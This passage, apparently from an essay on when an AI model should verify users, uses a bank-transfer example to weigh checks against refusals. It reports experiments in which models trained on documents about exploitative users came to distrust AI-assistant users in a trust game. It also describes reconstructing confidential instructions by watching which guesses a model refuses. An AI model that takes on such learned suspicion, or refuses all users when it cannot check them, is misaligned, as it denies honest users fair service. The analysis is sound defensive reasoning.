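Testing burdens honest users, but they also gain most from it when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask for such a transfer have the authority. Checking everyone inconveniences those 95 to catch at most five others. But when a wrong transfer costs 50, as explained in the last section, a careful assistant that couldn't check would refuse everyone, so the check lets the 95 get their transfers. When mistakes do little harm, the assistant can skip the check.

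This reply works only for checks that distinguish thieves from authorised sons. A question that both answer alike burdens the sons and protects nobody, which is a good reason to drop it even when the stakes are high. The check's value of 0.70 also depends on its never rejecting an authorised son. If it wrongly rejected one in 20, its value would fall to about 0.65. The average loss is small, but it falls entirely on the sons who are rejected.

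A more serious worry is that suspicion may fall unevenly on different groups. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues show how this could happen. They trained copies of a model on documents that attributed different motives to AI users. They also had the copies play a game in which they decide how much of $10 to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return some of it.

After seeing a partner make ten fair exchanges, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 if the partner was described simply as a person, but $3.70 if a partner with the same record was described as an AI-assistant user. The copy trained on well-meaning users sent about $8.60 in both cases. The copies' forecasts don't explain why they treated AI-assistant users differently, since both expected about $15 back from those users if they sent the full $10. The copies also still differed substantially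 when a person's record was labelled as verified by the platform.

When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text in an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the model endorsed the documents' claims 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Public reports about fraud and misuse could have a similar effect if they enter the training data of later models. The experiment concerned AI users in general and didn't test nationality, race or age. But if a model can learn to distrust users from descriptions of them, it could presumably learn to distrust other groups the same way.

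The best response is to let the requested action, rather than the person asking, trigger the test. If a bank checks the account holder's name on every large transfer to a new account, the assistant's impression of the user doesn't affect who has to pass the check. If a model decides case by case when to test, that impression can affect the decision, and the model's reasons may be hard to audit. Uniform rules can still have unfair effects. People who look after a relative without formal papers will fail a check on authority more often, and so will people whose names are spelled differently at different banks. A bank can at least measure those failures and offer another way to pass, such as a call to the relative.

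Asking a question may also teach a deceiver what to say. A thief who is asked "Is this account in your mother's name?" can infer which answer is more likely to get him help, and if the assistant refuses, he can start a new conversation and give a better answer. OpenAI describes a related problem with confidential instructions. Although a refusal reveals very little, a determined user can reconstruct a secret by guessing repeatedly and seeing which guesses the model refuses to discuss.

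This objection defeats tests that rely only on the user's answer, but it is much weaker against tests that compare the answer with something the user doesn't control. A thief who learns that the receiving account must be in the mother's name still has to obtain such an account, which is much harder than typing "yes". The assistant can also avoid giving the answer away by asking "Whose name is on the account?", much as the street check described earlier makes the customer supply the street, and the bank can limit the number of attempts.

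A bank should assume that thieves will eventually learn all its questions, and rely only on those that would still catch them. There may be no such question for catching a user who lies about their purpose. Once an assistant has checked the account and the user's authority, it should therefore choose a response it could defend for everyone likely to send the message. It should ask "What is this for?" only when the answer would help it do the job better.
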